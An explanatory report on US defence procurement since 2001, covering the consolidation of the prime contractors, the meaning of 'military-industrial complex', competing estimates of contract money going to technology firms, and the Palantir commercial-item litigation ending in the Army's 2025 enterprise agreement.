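# Defence contractors, the military-industrial complex and Silicon Valley firms in US government services since 2001

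## How the Pentagon buys, and who sold to it before 2001

The United States Department of Defense, usually called the Pentagon after its headquarters, makes very little of what it uses. Private firms build its aircraft, ships and missiles, write its software and clean its bases. For most of the period since the Second World War, its main suppliers were weapons makers. President Eisenhower had this industry in mind when he warned in 1961 of a "military-industrial complex". Since 2001 technology companies have joined them, many from Silicon Valley, the cluster of computing firms south of San Francisco. These companies launch military satellites, carry military communications and supply software that officers use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. SpaceX, Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon are among the best known. Critics fear that a government dependent on these firms will let them shape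 its policy. Defenders answer that the government still controls the money and the law, and that doing without commercial technology would be a bigger risk.

In September 2025, an executive order allowed the Department of Defense to also call itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on contractors describes this as a "secondary" designation, and only Congress can change the legal name.

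### From Congress to the contractor

The Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation, a law that sets aside a sum for a purpose. Each year Congress normally passes an authorization act, which sets defence policy and approves programmes, and an appropriations act, which supplies the money. When Congress misses the appropriations deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding and generally bars new programmes.

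Such extensions ended up covering all of fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). According to the Department of Defense's financial report for that year, Congress provided $861.5 billion in discretionary funding. Operation and maintenance, which covers fuel, repairs, civilian pay and contracted services, took $339.0 billion, and military pay took $185.6 billion. Buying equipment took $174.0 billion, and research, development and testing took $141.8 billion. In July 2025 Congress passed a separate law that added $153.3 billion for use over several years.

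The White House budget office then releases the money in instalments, a step called apportionment, and the Pentagon divides it among the armed services and agencies. A contracting officer, an official with legal authority to bind the government, signs a contract with a firm. A firm that contracts directly with the government is called a prime contractor, or prime, and may hire subcontractors.

Signing a contract creates an obligation, meaning that the government has legally committed the money. The Treasury pays later, as the firm delivers. A contract's ceiling is the most it could ever pay, and press releases tend to report this figure rather than the obligation. Suppose the Army signs a five-year agreement that lets it order up to $1 billion of software, and it orders $40 million in the first year. The ceiling is $1 billion and the obligation is $40 million. If the Army keeps ordering at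 that rate, the firm will have earned $200 million after five years, and the government will never have committed the other $800 million.

The Pentagon obligates far more money to contracts than any other federal agency. It committed $521 billion to unclassified contracts in fiscal 2025, or 64.5 percent of the total for all agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). That is well above the $315.8 billion that Congress appropriated for equipment and research, because a good deal of the operation and maintenance money also goes to firms. Software subscriptions and satellite services can come out of that account, so a count of weapons programmes alone would leave them out.

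### What an ordinary contract demands

Most of this buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, the standard rulebook for federal purchasing. Four of its demands matter here.

The first is competition, which normally means that an agency must publish what it wants, invite offers and judge them by criteria it has announced. It may make a sole-source award, a contract given to one firm without competition, only under listed exceptions, such as when only one supplier can do the work or the need is urgent. Congress wrote those exceptions into statute. The administration left them largely unchanged when it rewrote the FAR's competition rules in June 2025, probably because it had no power to alter them, according to Legis1, a news service summarising a Congressional Research Service report.

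The Pentagon awards about half of its contract money without competition. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) put the competed share of contract dollars at 50.1 percent in fiscal 2020, and at 54.2 percent on average over ten years. By number of contracts, the competed share is around 90 percent, because the Pentagon competes nearly all of its small and routine purchases. Once it has chosen a fighter or a submarine, however, it usually has to return to the original maker for more of them, and for upgrades and spare parts. For major weapons and electronics, the competed share of dollars is between 15 and 40 percent. In fiscal 2025, 7,294 companies each received at least nine-tenths of their unclassified Army, Navy or Air Force money without competition, and the total they received rose 57 percent to $97 billion, according to Bloomberg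 Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026).

When competition does not set the price of a larger contract, the firm must give the government data on its labour, materials and overhead costs and certify in writing that the figures are accurate, complete and current. If they turn out to be wrong, the government can cut the price afterwards. Government auditors may examine the firm's books, and on big contracts the firm must also keep its accounts by federal cost-accounting standards.

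A losing bidder can file a protest, a formal complaint that the agency broke the rules, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The agency must respond, and GAO has 100 days to decide. The winning firm normally has to stop work on the contract in the meantime.

These rules suit the products they were developed for. Only governments buy nuclear submarines, so a submarine has no market price, and an official with no rival offer to compare needs another way to judge whether the bill is fair. A software company, by contrast, sets its price by what customers will pay, spends heavily before the first sale and very little on each later copy, and has no reason to track its costs contract by contract. To sell under the full rules, it would have to build a second accounting system, show its margins to auditors and accept that a rival's protest could freeze the sale for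 three months. It would also have to wait for a budget that the Pentagon plans years ahead, while its product changed several times.

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Andrew Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at artificial-intelligence companies of various sizes and then interviewed some of them. They mostly regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying procedures, which Bowne ranks among the most significant obstacles. They preferred contracts that both sides negotiate, that allow changes along the way and that the buyer awards quickly. Because the respondents were willing to talk to a military lawyer about defence work, the study probably understates how many firms stay away for other reasons. *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National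 Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also lists "extraordinarily high compliance costs" among the barriers to new suppliers. Congress has created simpler procedures for commercial products and, through "other transaction" agreements, for prototypes, but the full FAR contract was the usual arrangement.

### Defence money in Silicon Valley

The Santa Clara Valley, now known as Silicon Valley, was orchard and ranch country before defence spending changed it, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, won defence contracts to make components from silicon, the material that gave the region its nickname. At first, the armed forces would pay high prices for small, reliable parts that civilian buyers could not yet afford, and their orders helped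 firms learn to make such parts cheaply.

The Pentagon also paid for research with no specific product in mind. Its research agency, DARPA, funded and worked on the foundations of computing and the internet, and its later projects contributed to Google, self-driving cars and Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Public money therefore paid for a good part of the groundwork for the modern technology that private firms brought to the government. But the Pentagon did not keep control of the results, and firms could take what they had learned to whichever customers paid best.

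### The 1993 dinner and the five primes

The end of the Cold War reduced Pentagon spending. The Defense Conversion Commission, a federal panel on the drawdown, described a defence market shrinking by 46 percent in real terms over five years. In the autumn of 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Perry told them the cuts would go much deeper and would last. People in the industry came to call the evening "the Last Supper". Norman Augustine, then head of the missile and aircraft firm Martin Marietta, attended and discussed the dinner on the radio programme On Point (2023). Within two years Martin Marietta had merged with Lockheed.

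The dinner encouraged defence mergers but did not start them, though later retellings often call it their cause. According to the fullest early account, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), mergers and sell-offs had been under way since 1986, and most of the guests already knew where budgets were heading. Aspin and Perry urged them to go further and faster but declined to choose which firms should survive. A 1993 Pentagon study had concluded that the country needed only two of its five makers of fighter aircraft and one of its three makers of bombers. Company heads learned at the dinner that the government would welcome mergers it might otherwise have resisted.

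Five primes came out of the consolidation: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Raytheon (now RTX). Sources differ on how many firms went in. The Pentagon's 2022 competition report gives 51, citing the Aerospace Commission's *Final Report* of November 2002, which has "more than 50 companies". The 1998 magazine article had already given 51, but it counted from 1984 and had Litton, an electronics firm, in place of General Dynamics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* (2005) starts in 1980 and counts roughly 75 major aerospace-related companies, and the Bulletin gives "more than 75". The counts seem to differ because they start in different years and define a major firm more or less strictly. The Pentagon's 51 is the official figure, but its precision is a little misleading.

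Counts by type of weapon are more useful, because they show how few alternatives a buyer has left. The Pentagon's report gives these numbers of American suppliers:

| Type of system | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the fall in the number of missile and aircraft contractors happened before 1998, when the government moved to block a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman and the two firms abandoned it. So the Pentagon helped cause the concentration it later complained about, and it had the means to block mergers when it chose.

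It is unclear whether the mergers did harm. In 1998 GAO reported finding little evidence of damage to the Pentagon so far, and according to the 2022 report, studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices. The report's concern is supply and innovation, because a buyer with one or two sources has few alternatives if one fails or stops trying.

The five primes now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract obligations, according to the Bulletin. The Congressional Research Service puts Lockheed Martin's fiscal 2023 contracts at $61.4 billion, compared with $24.1 billion for RTX and $22.9 billion for General Dynamics.

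### The Valley turns to consumers

Perry had expected the Pentagon to rely more on civilian industry as its own suppliers shrank. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* reprises a 1993 interview in which he advised the defence industry to depend on the commercial sector for electronics, semiconductors and software. His successors in charge of buying shared the idea. By 1998 one production line was making circuit cards for both the F-22 fighter and cars.

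Components could cross over in this way because a prime contractor bought them and handled the Pentagon's paperwork. Getting technology companies to sell directly was harder. In the 1990s personal computers and then the web gave them a worldwide market of consumers and businesses, and the new firms of the dot-com boom built for it. After the crash of the early 2000s, the founders of social networks and cloud-computing companies were earning too much from these customers to seek Pentagon work. The older defence firms stayed in the Valley and kept their federal contracts, but the growth was in commercial business. The Bay Area's distrust of the military since the Vietnam War also played some part.

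Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, gives a different account. In a 2024 essay, *The Defense Reformation*, he dates the split between commercial innovation and defence, which he calls "the Great Schism", from the Last Supper. The dates roughly fit, and consolidation did leave newcomers with fewer primes to approach. But the dinner was about makers of aircraft and missiles, and start-ups selling to consumers had reason enough to ignore the Pentagon anyway. Palantir also competes with the primes for Pentagon money, so an account that blames their consolidation serves its interests.

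On 10 September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the Pentagon's own bureaucracy an adversary that threatened the country's security. CNN's *Defense Secretary Declares War on the Pentagon's Bureaucracy* (2001) led with this criticism, but Rumsfeld also explained why many companies avoided selling to the Pentagon. In *Press Briefing on Transforming Pentagon Bureaucracy* (2001), he said that the department had once driven technological innovation but that private industry now led in many respects. A new weapon took twice as long to produce as in 1975, he said, while technology turned over every 18 to 24 months, so weapons were at least a generation old when they entered service. He added that the Pentagon's regulations had become "so burdensome that many businesses have simply chosen not to do business" with it.

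The remedies Rumsfeld announced were modest compared with the problems he had described. He told his senior officials to look for work that outside firms could do more cheaply, such as running warehouses, issuing cheques and supporting computer systems. He also asked them to streamline buying and to encourage innovation in what he called the department's "traditional supplier base". The speech contained no specific plan for bringing back the firms that had left.

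Al-Qaeda attacked New York and the Pentagon the next morning, and money and attention went to the wars that followed. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began an address at the National War College with several minutes of the same speech, then told the audience he was quoting Rumsfeld "practically verbatim", according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*.

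## What "military-industrial complex" means, and whether technology firms belong to it

President Dwight Eisenhower warned about the influence of private firms working with the Pentagon forty years before Rumsfeld sought to involve more of them. Eisenhower, a five-star general, gave the warning in his televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. The speech, transcribed in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, is more balanced than the phrase "military-industrial complex" suggests.

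Eisenhower said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers switched to making weapons when a war came. The Cold War had "compelled" the country to create a permanent arms industry. Three and a half million people worked directly in defence, and the country spent more on it each year than the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower called the need for this "imperative", but he feared that the combination of a huge military and a large arms industry might gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" over the government. The word "unsought" allowed for influence without a plot. A town that depends on a bomber factory, for example, will want more bombers whatever the factory's owners do. He described the danger as potential, and his remedy was an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry".

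Eisenhower also warned, in a less often quoted passage, that research had become so costly that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars, and that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". This warning is arguably more relevant than the one about arms makers to a dispute about software companies that advise the government they sell to.

Later writers often repeated Eisenhower's accusation without his acceptance that the complex was needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The “Military-Industrial Complex” Myth* (2004) objects to the broadcaster Bill Moyers's description of the complex as people who call for war and then feed on its corpse. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but the transcript of Eisenhower's speech confirms that he accused nobody of wanting war.

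The phrase is older than Eisenhower's speech. In 1947 the economist Winfield Riefler used it for the whole economic capacity that a country could bring to a war. Officials now call something close to this the "defence industrial base", meaning the firms, factories and workers that can supply the armed forces. That term does not imply that suppliers influence policy, whereas "military-industrial complex" has implied since Eisenhower that they do, or might. SpaceX, Palantir and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so they are part of the industrial base, but that does not settle whether they belong to the complex.

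### From a phrase to something testable

Five years before the speech, the sociologist C. Wright Mills made a broader claim in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that a small group at the top of the big corporations, the military and the executive branch made the important decisions, while most citizens had little say. Its members could agree without conspiring because they came from similar backgrounds and moved between the same few institutions.

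Gordon Adams, a political scientist, made a narrower argument in the early 1980s in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*. He described an "iron triangle" of contractors, the Pentagon and the congressional committees that handle defence. The committees approve the money, the Pentagon awards the contracts, and the firms provide jobs in members' districts, campaign contributions and posts for retiring officials. All three have reason to preserve the arrangement and keep outsiders away from it. This argument is easier to check than Mills's because a researcher can trace one weapon through the firm, the armed service and the committee and see who pushed for what.

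Eisenhower's phrase left out Congress. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, writes in Breaking Defense's *Ike Was Wrong* (2021) that the president meant to say "military-industrial-congressional complex" but cut "congressional", apparently because he feared the political reaction. Responsible Statecraft's *Time to Retire the Phrase ‘Military Industrial Complex’* also faults the speech for ignoring Congress. The Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, wants a more restrained foreign policy, so critics of military spending and critics of regulation both make this criticism.

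Greenwalt's larger complaint is that the phrase did harm. In the late 1940s and 1950s, he argues, government research and private companies worked closely together, rival teams tried out different ideas, and the country developed nuclear submarines, ballistic missiles and satellites in under five years each. In his account, Eisenhower's warning then gave politicians an excuse to control the industry. The Pentagon adopted centralised long-range budget planning in 1961, and a year later Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act, which created the duty to certify cost data. Established contractors adapted to these rules and newcomers stayed away, so the attempt to restrain the complex protected the firms already in it.

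Greenwalt's argument about newcomers is convincing, and it fits what artificial-intelligence companies told Bowne about contract law. His argument about the speech is weaker. He traces the centralising trend to a 1958 law, passed before Eisenhower spoke, and names no legislator who acted because of the warning. He also concedes that Eisenhower had a real case in mind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the Air Force manipulated information and worked with contractors to persuade members of Congress that America was falling behind in missiles. Evidence from spy planes and satellites had dispelled the "missile gap" by the time Eisenhower left office. Greenwalt has a good argument against some of the remedies, but his own account supports the claim that an armed service and its suppliers can push the government into spending more.

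The Quincy Institute's *Profits of War* (2025) gives a usable modern definition: the uniformed military and the arms industry collaborate to promote spending that serves them both, often regardless of what the country's security needs. Taken together with Adams's triangle, it yields three tests for any group of firms:

- **Money:** the firms receive a substantial amount of military spending.
- **Shared interest:** the firms and their military customers both gain when that spending grows.
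- **Sway:** the firms change what the government decides, which takes evidence about lobbying, appointments and advice as well as about sales.

A firm can meet the first two and fail the third, as a maker of army boots probably does.

### Counting the money

Contract figures for technology firms vary enormously, mostly because a single contract has several values. Jack Poulson, who runs Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that tracks government purchasing, described the problem in an early study, *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020). His example was JEDI, a cloud-computing contract that the Pentagon awarded to Microsoft in October 2019. The federal database listed its potential value as $10 billion and the amount obligated as zero. The Pentagon had guaranteed the winner only $1 million, and it cancelled the contract in 2021. Poulson also found a few entries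 with nothing obligated and a potential value of almost exactly one trillion dollars.

The largest commonly used figure for technology firms, at least $53 billion, is a total of contract ceilings, or maximum values. It covers the five largest publicly disclosed contracts that military and intelligence agencies gave to major technology firms between 2019 and 2022. The figure comes from González (2024), *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, written for the Costs of War project at Brown University.

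González also cites a lower figure of $28 billion, for awards to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet since 2018. It comes from Poulson (2022), in *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing*, which combined more than a thousand public records with press reports on classified contracts. For an ordinary contract with at least six months to run, Poulson took the midpoint between the obligation and the ceiling. For the biggest ones he had to make a judgement:

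- **Army goggles.** Microsoft's contract for augmented-reality goggles had a ceiling of $22 billion and obligations of $397 million. Poulson counted $5 billion.
- **Intelligence cloud.** The CIA had spoken of "tens of billions" for a contract shared by five firms. He assumed $10 billion, split evenly.
- **National Security Agency cloud.** He took a point halfway between Amazon's bid of $482 million and the $10 billion ceiling.
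- **Pentagon cloud.** He divided the $9 billion ceiling of JEDI's replacement equally among four firms, three months before the expected award.

These four assumptions produce about $23 billion of the $28 billion, and nearly all of Alphabet's share. The same four contracts have ceilings totalling about $51 billion if the intelligence cloud counts as $10 billion, so they probably make up most of González's $53 billion as well. The two totals then count much the same contracts in different ways, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Poulson tried to be conservative. An Army official said in 2022 that the Army itself could spend less than half of the goggles' ceiling, and the Army has since chosen Anduril, a start-up that makes drones and other autonomous weapons, to build the next version.

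Poulson had to estimate because public records have large gaps. The government's spending website, USAspending, omits classified contracts and "other transaction" agreements, such as the goggles contract. In August 2022 it listed $92.3 million in obligations to Amazon, although the company had by then won the National Security Agency contract. Purchases through resellers also obscure how much technology firms receive. Since 2018, for example, the government had awarded Dell over $2 billion for Microsoft software licences.

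The Quincy Institute count, published with Costs of War, uses obligations and covers every private contractor. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024 the Pentagon committed $2.4 trillion to contracts, in 2025 dollars, or 54 percent of its $4.4 trillion in discretionary spending. The five primes received $771 billion of it, including $313 billion for Lockheed Martin. In the report's appendix, removing the intelligence budget, whose contracts are secret, raises the share to 61 percent, while removing sales to foreign governments, which pass through Pentagon contracts, lowers it to 48 percent. Making both corrections brings it back to 54. The foreign-sales correction is rough, because the Pentagon partly or wholly paid for some of those contracts, but an error of a few points would not matter much here. The count measures how much goes to private firms in general and provides almost no information about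 technology firms, which were not among the top contractors by 2024.

The most recent figure comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which selected nine artificial-intelligence companies in July 2026. Each had recently won an award from the Pentagon's digital and AI office or owned a sizeable stake in a company that had. Together they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. Counting investors can inflate this total by including a large company whose own Pentagon sales have little to do with AI, but the total also leaves out many other defence-technology firms.

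| Count | Period | Total | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| González | 2019–2022 | at least $53 billion | Ceilings of five technology contracts |
| Poulson | 2018–2022 | $28 billion | Estimated value of awards to three firms |
| Quincy Institute | fiscal 2020–2024 | $2.4 trillion | Obligations to all private firms |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | last fiscal year | $5.8 billion | Money earmarked for nine AI firms |

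Poulson's estimate works out to about $6 billion a year, close to the Bulletin's figure for a different set of firms. Each is a little over 1 percent of what the Pentagon commits to contracts annually. Classified work would raise the share, but nobody outside the government can tell by how much. Even if the true figure were three times as large, it would be a small fraction of what the five primes receive, which is a third of the contract money.

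Measured by share of defence spending, technology firms were minor contractors up to 2025, but their position is changing quickly. Palantir's defence revenue has grown from a low base by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to a Brennan Center analysis that the Bulletin cites, and has totalled at least $1.4 billion since 2008. The Quincy Institute expects multi-year awards to SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril to put them among the top contractors within several years. A firm that receives a small share of spending can still supply something the armed forces cannot do without.

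### Who gains from a bigger budget

The second test divides the technology firms. Lockheed Martin's Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2023 equalled about 90 percent of its total sales that year, so it gains almost directly from a larger defence budget. Poulson estimates Microsoft's federal awards at about $3 billion a year, compared with total sales of $198 billion in its 2022 financial year. Microsoft has good reason to care which firm wins a cloud contract, but little stake in whether the defence budget grows by 5 percent. Amazon and Alphabet are in much the same position.

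Palantir, Anduril and, to a lesser degree, SpaceX have more at stake. The Bulletin attributes Palantir's move into profit in 2022 to a surge in military work. According to González, venture capital firms put nearly $100 billion into defence technology from 2021 to 2023, 40 percent more than in the previous seven years combined. Few start-ups can repay investment on that scale without large government orders.

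These firms say they are trying to break up the old complex. Besides blaming consolidation, Sankar of Palantir argues in *The Defense Reformation* that China's rise has put the country in an "undeclared emergency" and that the remedy is speed, competition and fewer rules. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, criticises Silicon Valley itself in *The Technological Republic* (2025), complaining that a generation of founders talked of lofty purposes and then built photo-sharing apps. In *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, Anduril grants that the primes employ patriots but says they specialise in hardware, work slowly and lack the software skills that future weapons need.

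Part of this case is sound. The primes' largest programmes, among them the F-35 fighter and the Sentinel nuclear missile, have run far over budget, and even the Quincy Institute, a critic of the new firms, accepts that they could provide better defence for less money if their products work. González doubts that they will, because venture funding rewards expensive products that reach the market before they have been proven in war. The claim that the Pentagon has shut out Silicon Valley is also exaggerated. When Poulson ranked technology companies by their federal contracts in 2020, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and police work. Palantir and Anduril were modest players beside IBM, Microsoft and Dell. His method favoured the newcomers as much as the other companies, since he ranked every company by three measures of contract value and kept its best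 result.

Firms that compete with the primes can still share their interest in higher defence spending. If Anduril wins an order that would have gone to Lockheed Martin, the budget need not grow, and some of the new firms' leaders have argued for this kind of switch. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the F-35 the worst value for money of any American combat system and suggested buying fewer of them and more unpiloted systems. But *Mobilize*, the 2026 book Sankar co-wrote, warns that the country faces its worst threat since the Cold War and that a third world war may already have begun. Readers who accept that will want to spend more on defence, whichever companies receive the money.

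The Quincy Institute sees two possible outcomes, in which either the new firms take business from the prime contractors or the budget rises enough to satisfy both. So far the budget has risen, helped by the extra money Congress voted in July 2025, and Bloomberg Government found that unclassified defence contracts grew 9 percent that fiscal year. Boeing won the contract for the next fighter, the F-47, and the planned Golden Dome missile shield has work for both old and new firms because it needs interceptors, satellites and software. While the total keeps growing, Palantir and Anduril can gain without Lockheed Martin losing, and both old and new firms have reason to want the growth to continue.

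## Buying what the market already sells: commercial items and enterprise agreements

Palantir and Anduril prefer to sell the Pentagon a finished product rather than bid for years of development work. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 favours them because it requires agencies to buy what the market already sells, "to the maximum extent practicable", before they pay anyone to build something new. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit quoted the Senate report on the Act, according to which buying proven products saves the government research costs and time, and avoids the need for detailed specifications and expensive testing.

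### What counts as commercial

Federal law defines a commercial product as one "of a type" that private buyers commonly use for non-government purposes and that a firm has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or at least offered to. A product can qualify before anyone outside government has bought it, and it still qualifies if the firm makes minor changes for a federal customer. The U.S. Code also lets Pentagon officials treat as commercial the products of nontraditional defence contractors, which are firms that have not recently done Pentagon work under its full cost-accounting rules. The Pentagon can therefore buy a data platform whose main customers are armies as a commercial product, in the same way as a laptop.

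The current law, *Preference for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* in the U.S. Code, requires an agency to describe its needs by function or performance where practicable. The agency must research the market before it writes new specifications or invites bids above a set value. It must then determine whether a commercial product meets its needs without changes, could meet them if modified, or would meet them if the agency changed its own requirements "to a reasonable extent". That last option puts pressure on officials to adapt their plans to the product.

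Congress strengthened the duty to buy commercial products in December 2025. An agency now has to determine that no suitable commercial product is available before it buys a non-commercial one, and a senior official must sign a memo confirming this. The same act removed the requirement for a formal determination by the Secretary of Defense and notice to Congress before the Pentagon could buy a major weapon system as a commercial product. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Chapter 247* now lists the section containing that requirement as repealed.

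The administration's 2025 rewrite of the FAR also cut the number of standard clauses in commercial contracts and put more weight on using existing government contracts. Agencies began applying the new text as a temporary departure from the old one, ahead of formal rulemaking. The changes address an old complaint, described by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), that the paperwork attached to commercial purchases had multiplied since 1994 and that agencies often still used non-commercial methods to buy things readily available on the market. The preference for commercial buying is in statute, so the rewrite could make it easier to follow but could not change it.

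### What the government gives up

A firm selling a commercial product does not have to certify its cost data. The theory is that the market has already tested the price, so an official can compare it with what other customers pay. This works well for laptops but less well for large software packages, because sellers usually negotiate each price privately and no two customers buy quite the same thing. Officials may ask a seller for information to help judge the price, but they do not get the certified breakdown of labour and overheads that a missile maker has to provide.

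The government also gives up rights in the code when it buys commercial software. When the Pentagon pays a firm to write software, the firm normally keeps the copyright, but the government may use, change and share the code, and can hand it to a competitor to maintain. With commercial software, it normally gets the same licence as any other customer, without the source code, so only the seller can repair or extend the product. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has the data to check how well proprietary systems perform.

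In return, the government avoids paying for development that may fail and gets a working product sooner. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the software does and how long the buyer will need it. An agency can replace a word processor much more easily than a system that holds its data and runs its daily work.

### The Army, Palantir and the duty to look

The leading case on the preference for commercial items concerned the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's main means of processing intelligence and passing it to units. The system's data architecture was more than ten years old, and in 2014 the Army began planning a second version. In December 2015 the Army issued a solicitation for a single contractor to design, develop and integrate the new version, with the first order reimbursing the firm's costs instead of paying a fixed price. Law360's *Army Wrongly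 Ignored Palantir In $206M Deal, Fed. Circ. Says* puts the purchase at $206 million.

Palantir believed that it already sold the central part of the system the Army wanted. Its Gotham software, marketed to businesses and governments since 2009, draws together data from separate databases so that analysts can search and map it. Both sides agreed in court that Gotham was a commercial product, so the judges didn't have to decide whether it met the definition. The dispute was about what the Army needed. The Army could buy a data platform if that was all it needed, but if it needed a new intelligence system that included one, the whole job could look like development, and no commercial product would fit.

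The best evidence against the Army came from studies it had commissioned or carried out itself. In July 2014 the non-profit research organisation MITRE recommended a hybrid, in which the Army would start from two commercial components and add to them. In an analysis a year later, the Army also favoured a hybrid and expected only minor development. But on 13 July 2015 it then issued a market research report concluding that the system "cannot be procured as a commercial product". The report named three missing features and asserted, with no supporting analysis, that significant portions of the work were unavailable commercially. Two days later the Army published a draft work statement for building the system.

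The Army's questions to the market also skewed its findings. Its first request for information asked firms about their experience of managing software development projects, which favoured companies that build software to order. Palantir complained that the second request did the same. In its market research report, the Army then marked Palantir down for giving no examples of relevant development experience.

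GAO rejected Palantir's protest in May 2016, and the company sued on 30 June. The next day the government issued a formal finding that no commercial item would meet the Army's needs. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. USA* (2016), Judge Marian Blank Horn of the Court of Federal Claims held that the Army had acted arbitrarily by never determining whether a commercial product could meet its needs, and barred it from going ahead with the solicitation. The government appealed, arguing that Horn had invented extra duties by writing that the Army should have "fully investigated" the options. In September 2018 the Federal Circuit rejected that argument, holding that her wording, read in context, meant no more than the statute's word "determine".

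The Army's position had some basis, since connecting an intelligence system to those of the other services takes development work and the solicitation encouraged bidders to reuse commercial products. The Army lost because it had not shown its reasoning. The courts ordered it to make the determination that the law required, but did not order it to buy Gotham.

In practice the result favoured Palantir. In December 2017, before the appeal was decided, Congress ordered every service with a version of the system to follow the commercial preference and certify to Congress that it would. By 2019 the Army had chosen Palantir to make the first deliveries under an arrangement possibly worth over $800 million in ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. Later orders under the programme show how little competition there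 can be after the first award. The contract-tracking site HigherGov lists a June 2025 order of up to $14.9 million for Palantir licences as "full and open competition", but only one firm bid. A smaller order the following month also drew one bid.

### Who can enforce the preference

Soon after the ruling, Steven Schooner, a specialist in procurement law, wrote in *Commercial Products and Services* that it appeared to put "vitality and urgency" into a long-standing requirement, though he asked in his subtitle whether the fuss was "much ado about nothing". A later case limited who could use the requirement. The software firm Percipient.ai sued the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, over a contract called SAFFIRE. According to Ward & Berry's *Federal Circuit, Sitting En Banc, Reverses Landmark Panel Decision on Bid Protest*, Percipient alleged that the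 agency had not seriously considered its product, so the main contractor, CACI, was building similar software from scratch.

Percipient wanted to work under CACI's contract but had not bid for the contract itself. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit ruled against it by seven votes to four. Only actual or prospective bidders may bring such a case, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only Actual or Prospective Bidders* (2025). A rival bidder can therefore sue an agency that skips its research before awarding a contract, but a firm hoping to supply the winner cannot sue over what happens later. Govini (2025), another software seller, told the Supreme Court that this would leave commercial firms powerless while existing contractors "slowly, expensively" built what they could have bought. Govini has a commercial interest in the matter, but the gap it identified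 is real. The December 2025 amendment partly fills it by requiring officials to record in writing why nothing on the market would do.

Palantir has since used the same law again, from a much stronger position. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it protested in May 2026 that the Defense Intelligence Agency was unlawfully refusing to consider a commercial product for MARS, which the agency had spent eight years developing to replace a Cold War-era system. The agency replied that MARS was built mostly from commercial off-the-shelf software. A senior national security official in the White House told Axios that "swift action" to let any company compete would not be surprising, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth could cancel MARS altogether. Ten years earlier Palantir had been an outsider trying to get the Army to look at its product, but now it was one of the Pentagon's established software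 suppliers. A White House official was also hinting at the outcome while the protest was still open, which is support that a small firm with the same right to compete would not have.

### From a pilot to an enterprise agreement

Unlike aircraft, software spreads through a military service from one office to the next. An office buys a few licences to try a product, and its staff load their data into it. Neighbouring offices then ask for accounts because they need that data. Some buy directly, while others buy through a reseller or get the product as part of a larger contractor's project. After several years, the service is paying different prices for the same product under dozens of contracts. Replacing these with a single contract at a bulk discount is often sensible.

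Urgency can speed up the first step. A contract record collected by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, shows that a buyer cited urgency to license a Palantir "pilot evaluation" for $4.5 million without competition in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Army's Vantage programme, which uses Palantir software to combine data on readiness, logistics, recruiting and finance, is an example of the later stages. In December 2024 the Army and Palantir extended the deal for up to four years, at $400.7 million with a ceiling of $618.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024).

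On 31 July 2025, the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir, a single contract under which a whole service or department buys a firm's software. The U.S. Army (2025) announced that the agreement merged 75 contracts and would last up to ten years. Palantir had been the prime contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60. The agreement gives the Army discounts that rise with volume, removes the fees that resellers had added, and lets other Pentagon agencies buy too.

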